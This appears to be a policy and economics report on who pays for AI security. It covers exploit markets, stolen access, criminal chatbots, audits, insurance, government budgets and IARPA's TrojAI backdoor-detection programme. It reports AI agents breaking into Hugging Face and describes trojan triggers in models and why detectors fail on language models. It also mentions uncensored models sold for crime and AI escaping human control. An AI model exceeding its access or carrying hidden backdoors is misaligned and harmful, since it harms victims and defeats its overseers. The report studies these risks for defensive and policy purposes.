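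California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its embedded assessments, over an attack in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assessments were probably not a response to the suit, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated three days earlier. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* links them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies voluntarily signed with President Trump in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how evaluators should do it. OpenAI was already using outside testers a year before the accord, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives trust in its safeguards as one reason. Reputation, the attack on Hugging Face and political pressure all seem to have contributed to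 the assessments.

These assessments don't fit neatly under harm prevention. Apollo is looking for models that hide what they are doing, and such a model would be an opponent able to adapt to the defence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a frontier developer should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction. Deliberate misuse and theft or tampering involve human attackers, so a single audit can meet both kinds of demand.

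### Who buys from safety start-ups

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded the start-up Andon Labs, reports in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that he sold primarily to researchers and that many safety start-ups depend on researchers and governments. If the wish to prevent harm drove most demand, one might expect more ordinary companies to buy safety products. The pool of customers is small, since academics have little money, and Petersson advises start-ups to charge more because buyers of such specialised work often have no other supplier. The essay is undated but treats GPT-4 as a current model, so the market has probably grown since. It also covers start-ups concerned with extreme risks from future AI, and a company that sells age checks might have many more customers.

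BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has published a case for founding AI safety companies. The essay concedes that markets price safety badly without regulation and that safety products can be hard to sell, but argues that founders can at least learn from revenue whether anyone wants their product. A reader commenting on the essay advised founders to enter the market through security, because companies already fear attacks and have budgets for preventing them. A start-up that took this advice would sell harm prevention under the name of security, and survey firms would count the sale as security spending.

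Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite a projection that demand for reducing AI risk will be worth $276 billion by 2030. Gartner's forecast for securing AI that year is $16.4 billion, about a seventeenth as much. The larger figure can't support the view that most demand is for preventing harm with no attacker involved until someone separates companies' spending on preventing such harm from their other work on AI risk.

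### What would remain without the rules

Some of this spending depends on a rule that legislators can withdraw. A supplier of hiring software that needed a complete file of tests and logs by August 2026 now has until December 2027, and a prudent supplier would delay part of the spending. Comparing suppliers' purchases before and after the postponement could show whether they were buying safeguards because of the law or for their own reasons. Nobody seems to have published that comparison yet.

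Character.AI is better evidence that demand can outlast any single rule. While families were suing it, the company excluded teenagers from open-ended chat, which California's law did not require. But liability depends on courts, and Judge Conway could have read product law the other way. Someone who thinks states drive demand could fairly cite both the lawsuits and the EU's fines as evidence, though they show the state acting as rule-maker, not as attacker.

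Reputation is the pressure that depends least on government. The Grok episode is a poor test of it, because X made its first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and the records don't separate the effect of the regulator from that of the bad press.

### Harms too large for a lawsuit

Liability works best where there is an identifiable victim and a harm that the company could have foreseen, as when a teenager's parents can go to court with chat logs. It works less well when an accident would cost more than the company owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets faces a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost other people $500 billion. The expected loss to others is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million a year, because it can't lose more than its $20 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than $20 million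 a year on prevention, even if the courts would hold it fully responsible.

Ordinary insurance does not close this gap, because many customers could suffer losses at once. Trout and colleagues note that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one faulty model could cause claims across thousands of policies. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers then withdrew cover. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and construction projects stalled.

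Their proposals include a mutual, an insurer that frontier developers would own together. Members would share one another's losses, so each would have a reason to inspect the others. They also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, and government backstops for losses that private money can't absorb. With a backstop, the state would pay for such losses even if no attacker caused them. Ralston, who invests in safety companies including Trout's, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety can be profitable. Ralston still expects the gravest dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control, to require public investment and international cooperation.

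### Assessors with little to lose

Assessors may lose access if they are too harsh, but they usually face no penalty for wrongly approving a model. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had shaped their judgement in drafting and redacting the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the assessors themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

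Financial ties can create the same pressure less visibly. Anthropic's standard for independence requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has its own rules. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises these for overlooking recent employment, pending job offers and donors' stakes in AI companies. It imagines an evaluator whose sister, still at the developer, offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. The example is exaggerated, but the point about donors is serious for non-profits, because an assessor that refuses a developer's money may still depend on gifts from people who own shares in one.

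Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient assessor, and observe a waiting period when they move to or from the industry. They also want payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They would have the auditors overseen by a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect firms that audit listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. To create demand, governments would require audits in their purchasing contracts. Trout is also a co-author of this paper, as are staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some of the people proposing more demand for auditing also supply it.

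Insurers offer another remedy, because they have to pay the claims if they approve a dangerous system. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and had a financial reason to want its tests to be strict. Insurers will have the same reason to want strict tests of AI only where they agree to cover it. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models, including the frontier developers that outside assessors are now inspecting.

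## Who buys and sells the means of attack

Many attackers buy tools from researchers, brokers or criminals, in markets with list prices, repeat customers and disputes over quality. Three kinds of product matter for AI security: undisclosed software flaws, stolen access to computer systems and AI accounts, and AI services sold for crime. Their prices help show which attackers can afford which attacks, and so which attackers a defender has to plan for.

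### Software flaws and their prices

"Selling a zero-day" can mean several transactions. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a draft guide to this trade, distinguishes four goods. A defect is a mistake in the software, an exploit is a working way to take advantage of it, and a chain combines several exploits to take over a whole device. The final customer wants access, for example to the messages on someone's phone. Software makers buy defects, brokers buy exploits, governments buy chains, and intelligence services and surveillance companies pay for access.

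The prices below come from several places. CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) reports what the Russian security company BI.ZONE found on criminal forums, and Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) lists individual advertisements. SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* covers a criminal case. Google's reward comes from SecurityWeek too, and the broker's offer from *What Is a Bug Worth?*

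| What is for sale | Price | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a published flaw in website software | $500 to $10,000 | Asking prices on forums |
| Zero-day exploit for corporate equipment | $50,000 to $100,000 or more | Asking prices on forums |
| Zero-day exploit for Microsoft's Exchange mail server | $200,000 | One advertisement, May 2026 |
| Eight exploits stolen from an American defence contractor | $1.3 million, about $162,500 each | An actual sale |
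| Lasting control of a Google Pixel phone's security chip, with no action by the owner | Up to $1.5 million | Google's advertised reward |
| Takeover of a phone by text message, with no action by the owner | Up to $9 million | A broker's advertised offer, 2024 |

Only the $1.3 million is known to have been paid. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a companion to the draft guide, ranks court records and government disclosures well above brokers' offers as evidence of prices, and forum listings lower still. It estimates that brokers have usually paid 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum.

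Sellers of exploits can receive far less than the advertised price, as one confirmed sale shows. Peter Williams, who ran Trenchant, the spyware and zero-day division of the contractor L3Harris, stole eight exploits meant only for the United States and its allies and sold them to Operation Zero. This Russian broker has publicly offered up to $20 million for an exploit, but Williams received less than a hundredth of that for each one. His exploits may have been less valuable than those advertised, and he may have had little room to bargain because they were stolen.

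Sellers can charge more for an exploit that works reliably on current software and that nobody else has. Oleg Skulkin, who heads threat research at BI.ZONE, says the price falls as the seller offers the exploit to more people. Governments usually want to be the only customer, while criminal sellers often sell the same flaw several times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*.

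Buyers and sellers of exploits find it hard to trust each other because a buyer who has fully examined an exploit no longer needs to pay for it. Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a New York security firm, writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) that customers generally can't inspect an exploit before buying, and that it may lose its value while they hesitate. Brokers manage the risk with secrecy agreements and with slow payment, which gives the buyer time to discover that an exploit doesn't work. Stephen Sims, who teaches exploit writing and sells exploits, told Infosecurity Magazine that the money can take six months to arrive.

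Sellers also have reason to be wary of their buyers. The American broker Adriel Desautels left the business after a leak in 2015 revealed that one client, the Italian company Hacking Team, had been supplying oppressive governments. More recently, a Virginia start-up, IRIS C2, offered between $10,000 and $7 million for exploits. Krebs on Security (2026) found that one of the two men behind it had pleaded guilty to selling unregistered securities, and that both had run fake intelligence companies.

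It can be hard to tell whether the exploits advertised on criminal forums exist. BI.ZONE studied advertisements for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026 and could check 70 per cent of them against public records of flaws. For 77 per cent of those, no public description had appeared by November, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). BI.ZONE, which sells threat monitoring, presents this as a sign of hidden danger, but an invented flaw would never get a public description either. Antipov (2026) notes in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются* that the researchers offer no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims. BI.ZONE also found one criminal shop asking $100 to $5,000 for exploits without giving a version number or any proof that they worked, according to CNews' *В даркнете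 снизилась доля объявлений о продаже ВПО* (2026).

### What states and criminals pay for

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days that attackers used before the maker released a fix. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google paid for this work itself, and it sells security services. Its researchers could link 42 of the flaws to a type of attacker, as The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports:

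| Type of attacker | Zero-days, confirmed or likely | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 | 21% |

Counting only firm attributions, Google linked more zero-days to surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to state spies for the first time. The vendors had 15 and the states 12, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026). Clement Lecigne, a Google engineer, told The Record that most of these vendors "primarily sell to nation-states", so states are probably behind nearly four fifths of the attributed zero-days. Verizon, however, attributes only 17 per cent of breaches to espionage. Criminals commit most break-ins, but they can usually manage with stolen passwords, deceptive emails and published flaws.

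The split leaves out 48 flaws that Google couldn't attribute. It also includes only flaws that someone has detected and fixed. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers used it against one dissident or 500 companies. Because spies are harder to detect than extortionists, the true share for states may be higher.

States and surveillance vendors pay for secrecy and reliability because once somebody notices an exploit, they can no longer use it against any target. More than half of the zero-days attributed to state groups targeted security appliances and network-edge equipment such as routers, where monitoring software seldom runs. Surveillance vendors concentrated on phones and browsers. Several of the exploit chains researchers found in 2025 combined three or more flaws.

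Criminals want many victims and a quick return. In 2025, a group claiming links to the CL0P extortion gang used a flaw in Oracle's business software weeks before Oracle had a fix, then emailed executives at numerous organisations to say it had stolen their data. The emails exposed the flaw, but by then the group no longer needed it to stay secret. Some forum sellers include lists of vulnerable websites with an exploit, which would be of little use to a spy with one target.

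An ordinary company can protect itself from most of this trade by fixing published flaws quickly, because exploits for those flaws are the cheapest and criminals buy them. An organisation that interests states has to assume that someone will get in through an unknown flaw, for which no fix exists, and spend money on limiting what the intruder can reach. This is one argument for frontier developers to keep model weights on isolated networks.

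### Companies that buy flaws to fix them

Software makers buy flaws through reward schemes, or bug bounties. Google paid a record $17.1 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to Інше ТВ's *Користувачі самі винні* (2026). That is an average of at most about $24,000 each, less than half of what criminals ask for a single zero-day exploit. The company usually needs only the defect and proof that it is real, whereas a broker's customer wants an exploit that works every time. The researcher can sell legally, without having to wonder who the flaw will hurt. In 2025 Google also set up a separate reward scheme for flaws in its AI products (Google, 2026), which makes it a direct buyer of AI security.

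In a reward scheme, the seller hands over the flaw first and trusts the company to pay fairly. The company has to read every report it receives, and AI has made this much more work. According to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*, the database company Turso, which closed its scheme in May 2026, complained that a worthless report takes perhaps a minute to produce and hours to check.

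Figures from curl, a free tool for transferring data that much other software relies on, show the effect. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15 per cent of reports used to describe real flaws, but fewer than 5 per cent did in 2025, when the number of reports doubled. Curl's volunteers therefore read twice as many reports and found fewer real flaws. Stenberg ended payments for reports in January 2026. Intel stopped paying cash rewards in September, and Google paused its rewards for open-source software in October because most of the automated reports were invalid.

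These closures leave researchers who find real flaws with fewer companies they can legally sell to, while brokers still advertise payouts in the millions.

### Stolen access to systems and AI accounts

Some criminals specialise in breaking into companies and selling the access to others, who use it to steal data, demand a ransom or resell it. According to CNews' *Предложение корпоративных доступов на теневом рынке выросло на 20%* (2026), BI.ZONE counted 150 per cent more advertisements for corporate access in 2025 than in 2024, and a further 20 per cent more in 2026. The typical price is now $500 to $600. Administrator rights or access to critical business systems cost $2,000 to $5,000 or more, because the buyer can profit from them sooner.

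Sellers earn trust by stating the type of connection and level of rights they offer and showing that the access still works. A good reputation also raises the price, according to CNews' *Вышло исследование теневых ресурсов «Threat Zone 2026»* (2026). BI.ZONE watched more than 500 sites and closed channels for this study, but sellers have been moving to private chats since the largest forums were blocked, so its counts probably miss a growing share of the trade.

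Evidence on AI accounts is much thinner. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports a small but distinct trade in resold OpenAI credits on cybercrime forums, without giving prices. Buyers might want the credits to save money, hide their identity or collect outputs for distillation. Access to a company's own AI assistant could be worth more to a thief. BI.ZONE says the most valuable stolen data includes sessions that are already logged in, because they let the buyer act as a legitimate user. If that user's assistant can read mail and shared files, the buyer can use it to read them too.

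Stolen access takes one to two weeks to sell on average, though the most sought-after offers sell within three days. A company that ends old sessions and replaces exposed passwords within days can often make the stolen access useless before anyone uses it. Giving an AI agent narrow permissions also helps, since its stolen account would then be worth hundreds of dollars to a criminal instead of thousands.

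### AI services sold for crime

After ChatGPT appeared, sellers began advertising chatbots that would help with crimes ordinary models refuse to discuss. *Malla* (2024) examined 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and identified 14 such services. One of them, FreedomGPT, said it used an uncensored model called Liberty, but Liberty's download link led to a free public model, an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2.

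Free alternatives limit what sellers can charge for uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studied 16,106 listings on three forums and found skilled users publishing instructions for running such models at home. One shared a program for building a personal "DarkGPT" from any of several free models. Sellers can still charge for convenience, but not for scarce knowledge. Customers also can't easily check which model is answering them, so they have little reason to pay extra for one advertised as special.

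Hughes and colleagues found that these services attracted many requests but had little practical effect. They collected 97,895 forum discussions related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read more than 3,000 of them closely. WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, never appeared in 25 or more discussions at a time. Most people who adopted AI used mainstream products, and skilled programmers got the most out of them. Beginners did better with ready-made attack scripts than with AI. AI had the most effect in areas that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots, fake search results and some romance scams.

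The forums provide good evidence about beginners and small traders, but much weaker evidence about organised gangs, which the study excludes, and sellers who now work through private channels. Anyone whose AI tool found valuable flaws would also have strong reason not to discuss it in public.

The studies suggest that banning dark-web chatbots would achieve little. Criminals mostly want the same models as everyone else, so the important defences are the mainstream developers' own. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting harm.

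### What AI is doing to the price of flaws

Some kinds of software flaw have become very cheap to find. Researchers at the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security built an AI system that found more than 300 critical zero-days in plugins for WordPress, the website software, in 72 hours, at an average cost of about $20 each, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026). Steven Yu of TrendAI warned that finding flaws in better-written software would cost more, since many of these plugins are maintained by volunteers without security budgets. In November the reporter Greg Otto, who has no coding experience, spent six hours with two free models and found a serious flaw in a plugin used by more than 40,000 sites, according to his *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026).

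The cost of finding flaws has also fallen for well-defended software. In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint tested generally available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. An early attempt cost $350 and didn't find it. A model found it for $43 in July, and another for $4.24 in September. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and its testers knew there was a flaw to find. Anyone searching without that knowledge also pays for the searches that find nothing.

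Criminals' asking prices were stable in August 2026, according to BI.ZONE, because AI tools could not yet write a complete working exploit and attackers still needed specialists. Other evidence suggests that attackers won't need them for long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reported that the security company Forescout had tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models and found that half could produce working exploits without help, whereas 93 per cent of models had failed such tasks a year earlier. In May Google described the first zero-day exploit that an attacker was known to have developed with AI, according to Rowe's *Google Reports a First* (2026).

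The best-studied case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners from 7 April 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach differential access. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months.

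Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so they were also searching much harder. In curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

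AI may affect prices most by shortening the time before someone else finds and fixes a flaw. D'Antoine calls a zero-day in heavily searched software a "half-day", because the buyer has to assume that it will expire soon. The expected life of an exploit is one divided by the chance, each month, that somebody fixes the flaw:

value of an exploit = value per month ÷ monthly chance of a fix

Suppose, with invented figures, that an exploit is worth $100,000 a month to an intelligence agency. If the monthly chance of a fix is 5 per cent, the exploit lasts 20 months on average and is worth $2 million. If AI raises that chance to 25 per cent, the exploit lasts four months on average and is worth $400,000. A researcher who needs $1 million to develop it will stop, unless AI has also cut development costs. The agency may have to buy five exploits to cover the 20 months that one used to cover, so its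 spending may not fall even if prices do.

Software makers are fixing more flaws. Microsoft fixed 79 in March 2026 and 966 in September, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. It fixed more than 1,400 in October, only one of which attackers were known to be using, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Agencies or brokers may have been holding some of the others in reserve, but outsiders can't tell how many.

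The market for software flaws seems to be dividing, with ordinary flaws getting cheaper and the hardest ones holding their value. In April 2026 Google changed its rewards with AI in mind. It raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million and cut standard payments for Chrome, giving priority to flaws that AI tools still struggle to find, as TechRadar reports. Google expects its total payments to rise this year, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek disputes that discovery is becoming a commodity, citing the up to $9 million that brokers pay for a smartphone exploit chain. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. Google's changes are better evidence than the $9 million figure, which brokers were already advertising in 2024 and which therefore can't show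 how prices have moved since.

Restricting access to Mythos gave defenders a head start of uncertain length. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that freely downloadable models are catching up, which no developer's access rules can prevent. Pérez-Cruz, in *A Mythos moment?*, written for the Bank for International Settlements, adds that the costs of attack and defence may now favour attackers. Finding a flaw has become cheap, but Yu's team needed 30 to 60 minutes to verify each one by hand. Researchers at 1Password found that about half of the AI-written fixes they tested left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Defenders will therefore probably need to spend more on checking and installing fixes than on finding flaws.

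### Where state and criminal buyers meet

In July 2025 a gang linked to the Russian criminal group Evil Corp exploited a zero-day at the same time as other attackers. One of those attackers appeared to overlap with RomCom, which has carried out both extortion and espionage. According to Charrier and colleagues, Chinese espionage groups used to keep their exploits to a few well-resourced teams but now seem to pass them on quickly to others.

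Brokers also connect state and criminal buyers. Operation Zero advertised to foreign intelligence agencies and to customers outside NATO, The Record reported, and the US Justice Department says its clients include the Russian government. The US Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen American tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to The Stack. Once a broker resells an exploit, the original seller cannot control whether a state or a criminal uses it.

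Private companies also sell stolen access to states. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a US indictment of March 2025 alleges that the Chinese company i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Even the lowest price was more than 16 times the typical price of access to a whole company on the criminal market. A state pays for access to the particular person it wants to watch, while a criminal will take any company that might pay. Spies are the most frequent attackers of industrial firms, followed by ransomware gangs, and these firms account for a fifth of the access that BI.ZONE saw for sale.

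This overlap makes it harder to say who drives demand for protection. If a criminal uses one of the exploits that Williams sold, the victim will buy security because of a crime, but the exploit existed because the United States and its allies were willing to pay for it.

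## What governments spend on AI security and what they require

Governments are among the main buyers of exploits, but they openly spend very little on protecting AI systems. The centre that tests frontier models for the US government received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, less than 0.4% of what Gartner expects customers worldwide to spend on securing AI in 2026. If governments are the main customers for AI security, much of their spending must be in secret budgets or recorded under other names.

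Governments can also raise spending on AI security by making rules for developers, but few current rules require anyone to defend a model against another state.

### Budgets for testing models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency in the US Commerce Department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and received $10 million a year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Many people in Washington want to raise that sum but disagree about how much. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the agency's plan for 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has estimated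 what the centre's tasks would cost.

| Sum | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| $10 million a year, 2024 to 2026 | What CAISI received from Congress |
| About $15 million, 2026 | The same money plus part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund |
| $20 million a year | The House bill |
| $26 million a year | IFP's estimate for a limited version of the centre |
| $28 million, 2027 | NIST's plan, up from a base of $11 million |
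| $84 million a year | IFP's estimate for everything the Trump administration has asked the centre to do |
| Close to $100 million a year | The estimate of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsors the House bill |

IFP sorted the centre's tasks into four groups, estimated how many people each would need, and put the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year (a $195,200 salary multiplied by 1.8 to cover other costs). At this rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves almost nothing for computers. The largest group of tasks, developing tests and standards, would cost $24.6 million alone. The full $84 million also includes managers, support staff, contracts and computing power. IFP sets computing at 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year.

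IFP campaigns for a bigger CAISI, so its estimate may be generous. In April 2026, IFP and companies such as Workday signed a letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urging Congress to spend more on NIST and its AI work. But Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, also told Obernolte that the centre could use more money, because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies.

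The administration's plan would raise CAISI's budget while cutting that of its parent agency, NIST. Gates and Szakal show NIST's total falling from $1,847 million in 2026 to $854 million in 2027, and funding for its laboratories falling by about 14 per cent. House appropriators want to restore much of the total, but proposed slightly less for the laboratories than the administration did.

Only some of CAISI's work is AI security. Gates and Szakal list tests of commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studies of Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assessments of how fast AI is progressing. Checking a Chinese model for a hidden backdoor is AI security because it protects people who want to use the model, but assessing Chinese developers' progress is intelligence about a competitor and does not make any AI system safer.

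The new interest in testing came from fear of what models could do rather than from a known theft. According to IFP, after Anthropic released Mythos, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank heads to a meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

Britain gives AI testing a higher priority than the United States does. IFP calculates that if the United States devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain devotes to its AI Security Institute, it would spend $850 million a year. That figure reflects Britain's relative priority, not its actual spending, because the US budget is much larger. In the European Union, the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an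 analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The office's regulatory powers therefore allow it to become a customer for assurance.

### TrojAI, a purchase by the intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies were funding AI security research before most companies had heard of it. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a programme called TrojAI. Work began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes what the programme achieved.

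An AI trojan is a backdoor hidden in a model. The model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, so testing it on ordinary inputs would not reveal the backdoor. For example, if an agency uses a model to spot intruders on its network, an attacker who has tampered with the training data could teach the model to treat any traffic containing a certain pattern as harmless. The attacker could then put that pattern in every later attack.

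IARPA wanted methods that could inspect a finished model, because organisations often get models from vendors or public repositories and can't see how they were trained. The research teams came from universities and from contractors such as SRI International. Separate testers, including NIST and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, prepared models with and without trojans. They kept some secret and ran the teams' detectors on them, so the teams couldn't tune their detectors to the answers. NIST also ran a public leaderboard, and outside researchers could use the programme's datasets.

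The teams developed two main kinds of detector. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, because in large ones the traces of a trojan become too faint to stand out. The other, called trigger inversion, works backwards to find the trigger. With a model that labels photographs, for example, it might search for a small patch that changes the label on almost any picture. Trigger inversion needs much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

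Both approaches failed on large language models, because a trigger in text can be an idea or the course of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search. Reese and colleagues call these models an unsolved "security crisis". They also found that nobody can yet remove a trojan from any model without risking damage to its normal performance or leaving part of the backdoor behind. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

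TrojAI is good evidence that states drive demand for AI security as buyers, but weaker evidence that they drive it as attackers. The customer wanted to protect systems that matter to US intelligence, and hostile agencies are an obvious source of backdoors in those systems. But the final report mostly refers to "malicious actors", and a bank that downloads a model from a public repository runs the same risk from criminals. The teams also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model that has learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them has an accidental flaw that an attacker could exploit. Some of the programme's methods can therefore also help with harm prevention.

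The government also funded work that depended on a private company. The teams could start on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, because it was one of the first whose weights researchers could examine. Since IARPA published so much, other organisations could use the results for free, and that use would not appear in any count of demand.

### What secret budgets could hide

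IARPA's money comes from the intelligence budget, and the government publishes little more than that budget's total. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* gives $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program in 2026 and $31 billion for military intelligence, or $109.1 billion together. These totals don't show how much the agencies spend on protecting their own AI systems, testing other people's, or helping developers keep spies out.

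It is still possible to work out how large the hidden part would have to be. If the agencies spent one dollar in every thousand on AI security, they would spend $109 million, almost 11 times CAISI's appropriation. To match Gartner's figure for the whole world's purchases, they would have to spend:

$2.835 billion ÷ $109.1 billion = 2.6 per cent

The agencies could plausibly spend one dollar in a thousand on AI security, since they handle secrets and are adopting AI quickly, but more than one dollar in 40 would be a lot for a single subject. Secret spending probably makes the US government a much bigger customer than its public budgets show, but not the main one. It could quickly become the main one, since the agencies have requested $132 billion for 2027, and the requested increase alone is eight times Gartner's estimate of the AI security market.

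The administration's defence budget request for 2027 includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This money would buy computing capacity rather than AI security. But if a twentieth of it, a share invented for illustration, went on protecting that capacity, the government would spend $2.3 billion, nearly as much as Gartner expects all customers to spend in 2026. Spending on that scale could make the state the largest buyer of AI security through its own data centres, long before anyone builds the ones that Nevo proposes.

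### Setting public money beside private money

| What someone counted | Sum | Why it doesn't measure demand for AI security |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $10 million | Pays for tests of other people's models, and partly for studying rivals |
| All of NIST's AI research, including CAISI, 2026 | Up to $55 million | Includes general work on measuring AI |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026 | $235 million | Covers export controls on many technologies |
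| Government-owned AI infrastructure, 2027 request | $46 billion | Buys computing capacity |
| US intelligence, 2026 | $109.1 billion | Covers all intelligence work |
| Gartner's forecast for securing AI, 2026 | $2.835 billion | Includes sales to governments, and leaves out most of what developers do for themselves |

The Bureau of Industry and Security polices exports of advanced technology, including AI chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the bureau's 2026 budget, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes raising it to $414.2 million to protect technology "from foreign adversaries". Of the civilian budgets in the table, the bureau's is the most plainly aimed at hostile states, and it is more than 23 times the size of CAISI's. The money pays for officials who stop exports, but it doesn't make developers' networks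 harder to break into.

The public and private figures also overlap. If a tax office spent $500,000 on an AI gateway, Gartner's forecast should include the sale, but CAISI's budget would not change, and the tax office might record the purchase under general computing. Measuring the government's share of the market would require going through every agency's accounts or persuading vendors to separate public customers from private ones.

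The comparison is fairer for the testing of frontier models, because governments and companies pay for similar work. Private money dominates the open part of this market. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest at least $400 million a year, which is 40 times CAISI's appropriation and almost five times what IFP thinks a fully equipped centre would need.

### Which attackers the rules have in mind

The state could still be the main driver of demand if its rules forced private companies to spend on AI security. But two of the main American measures, the executive order and the White House Accord, are voluntary for developers, and the binding ones mostly restrict who may use or sell a model.

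| Measure | Force | Attackers in view | Does it require protection against states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | "Adversaries" who steal intellectual property, and criminals who use AI | No, and it mentions no country |
| Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Binding | Adversaries who might exploit a jailbreak | Only by cutting off foreign users |
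| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Models that break into other systems; misuse in cyber, biological and chemical attacks | No |
| Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic | Binding on defence contractors | Anthropic, as a supplier | No |
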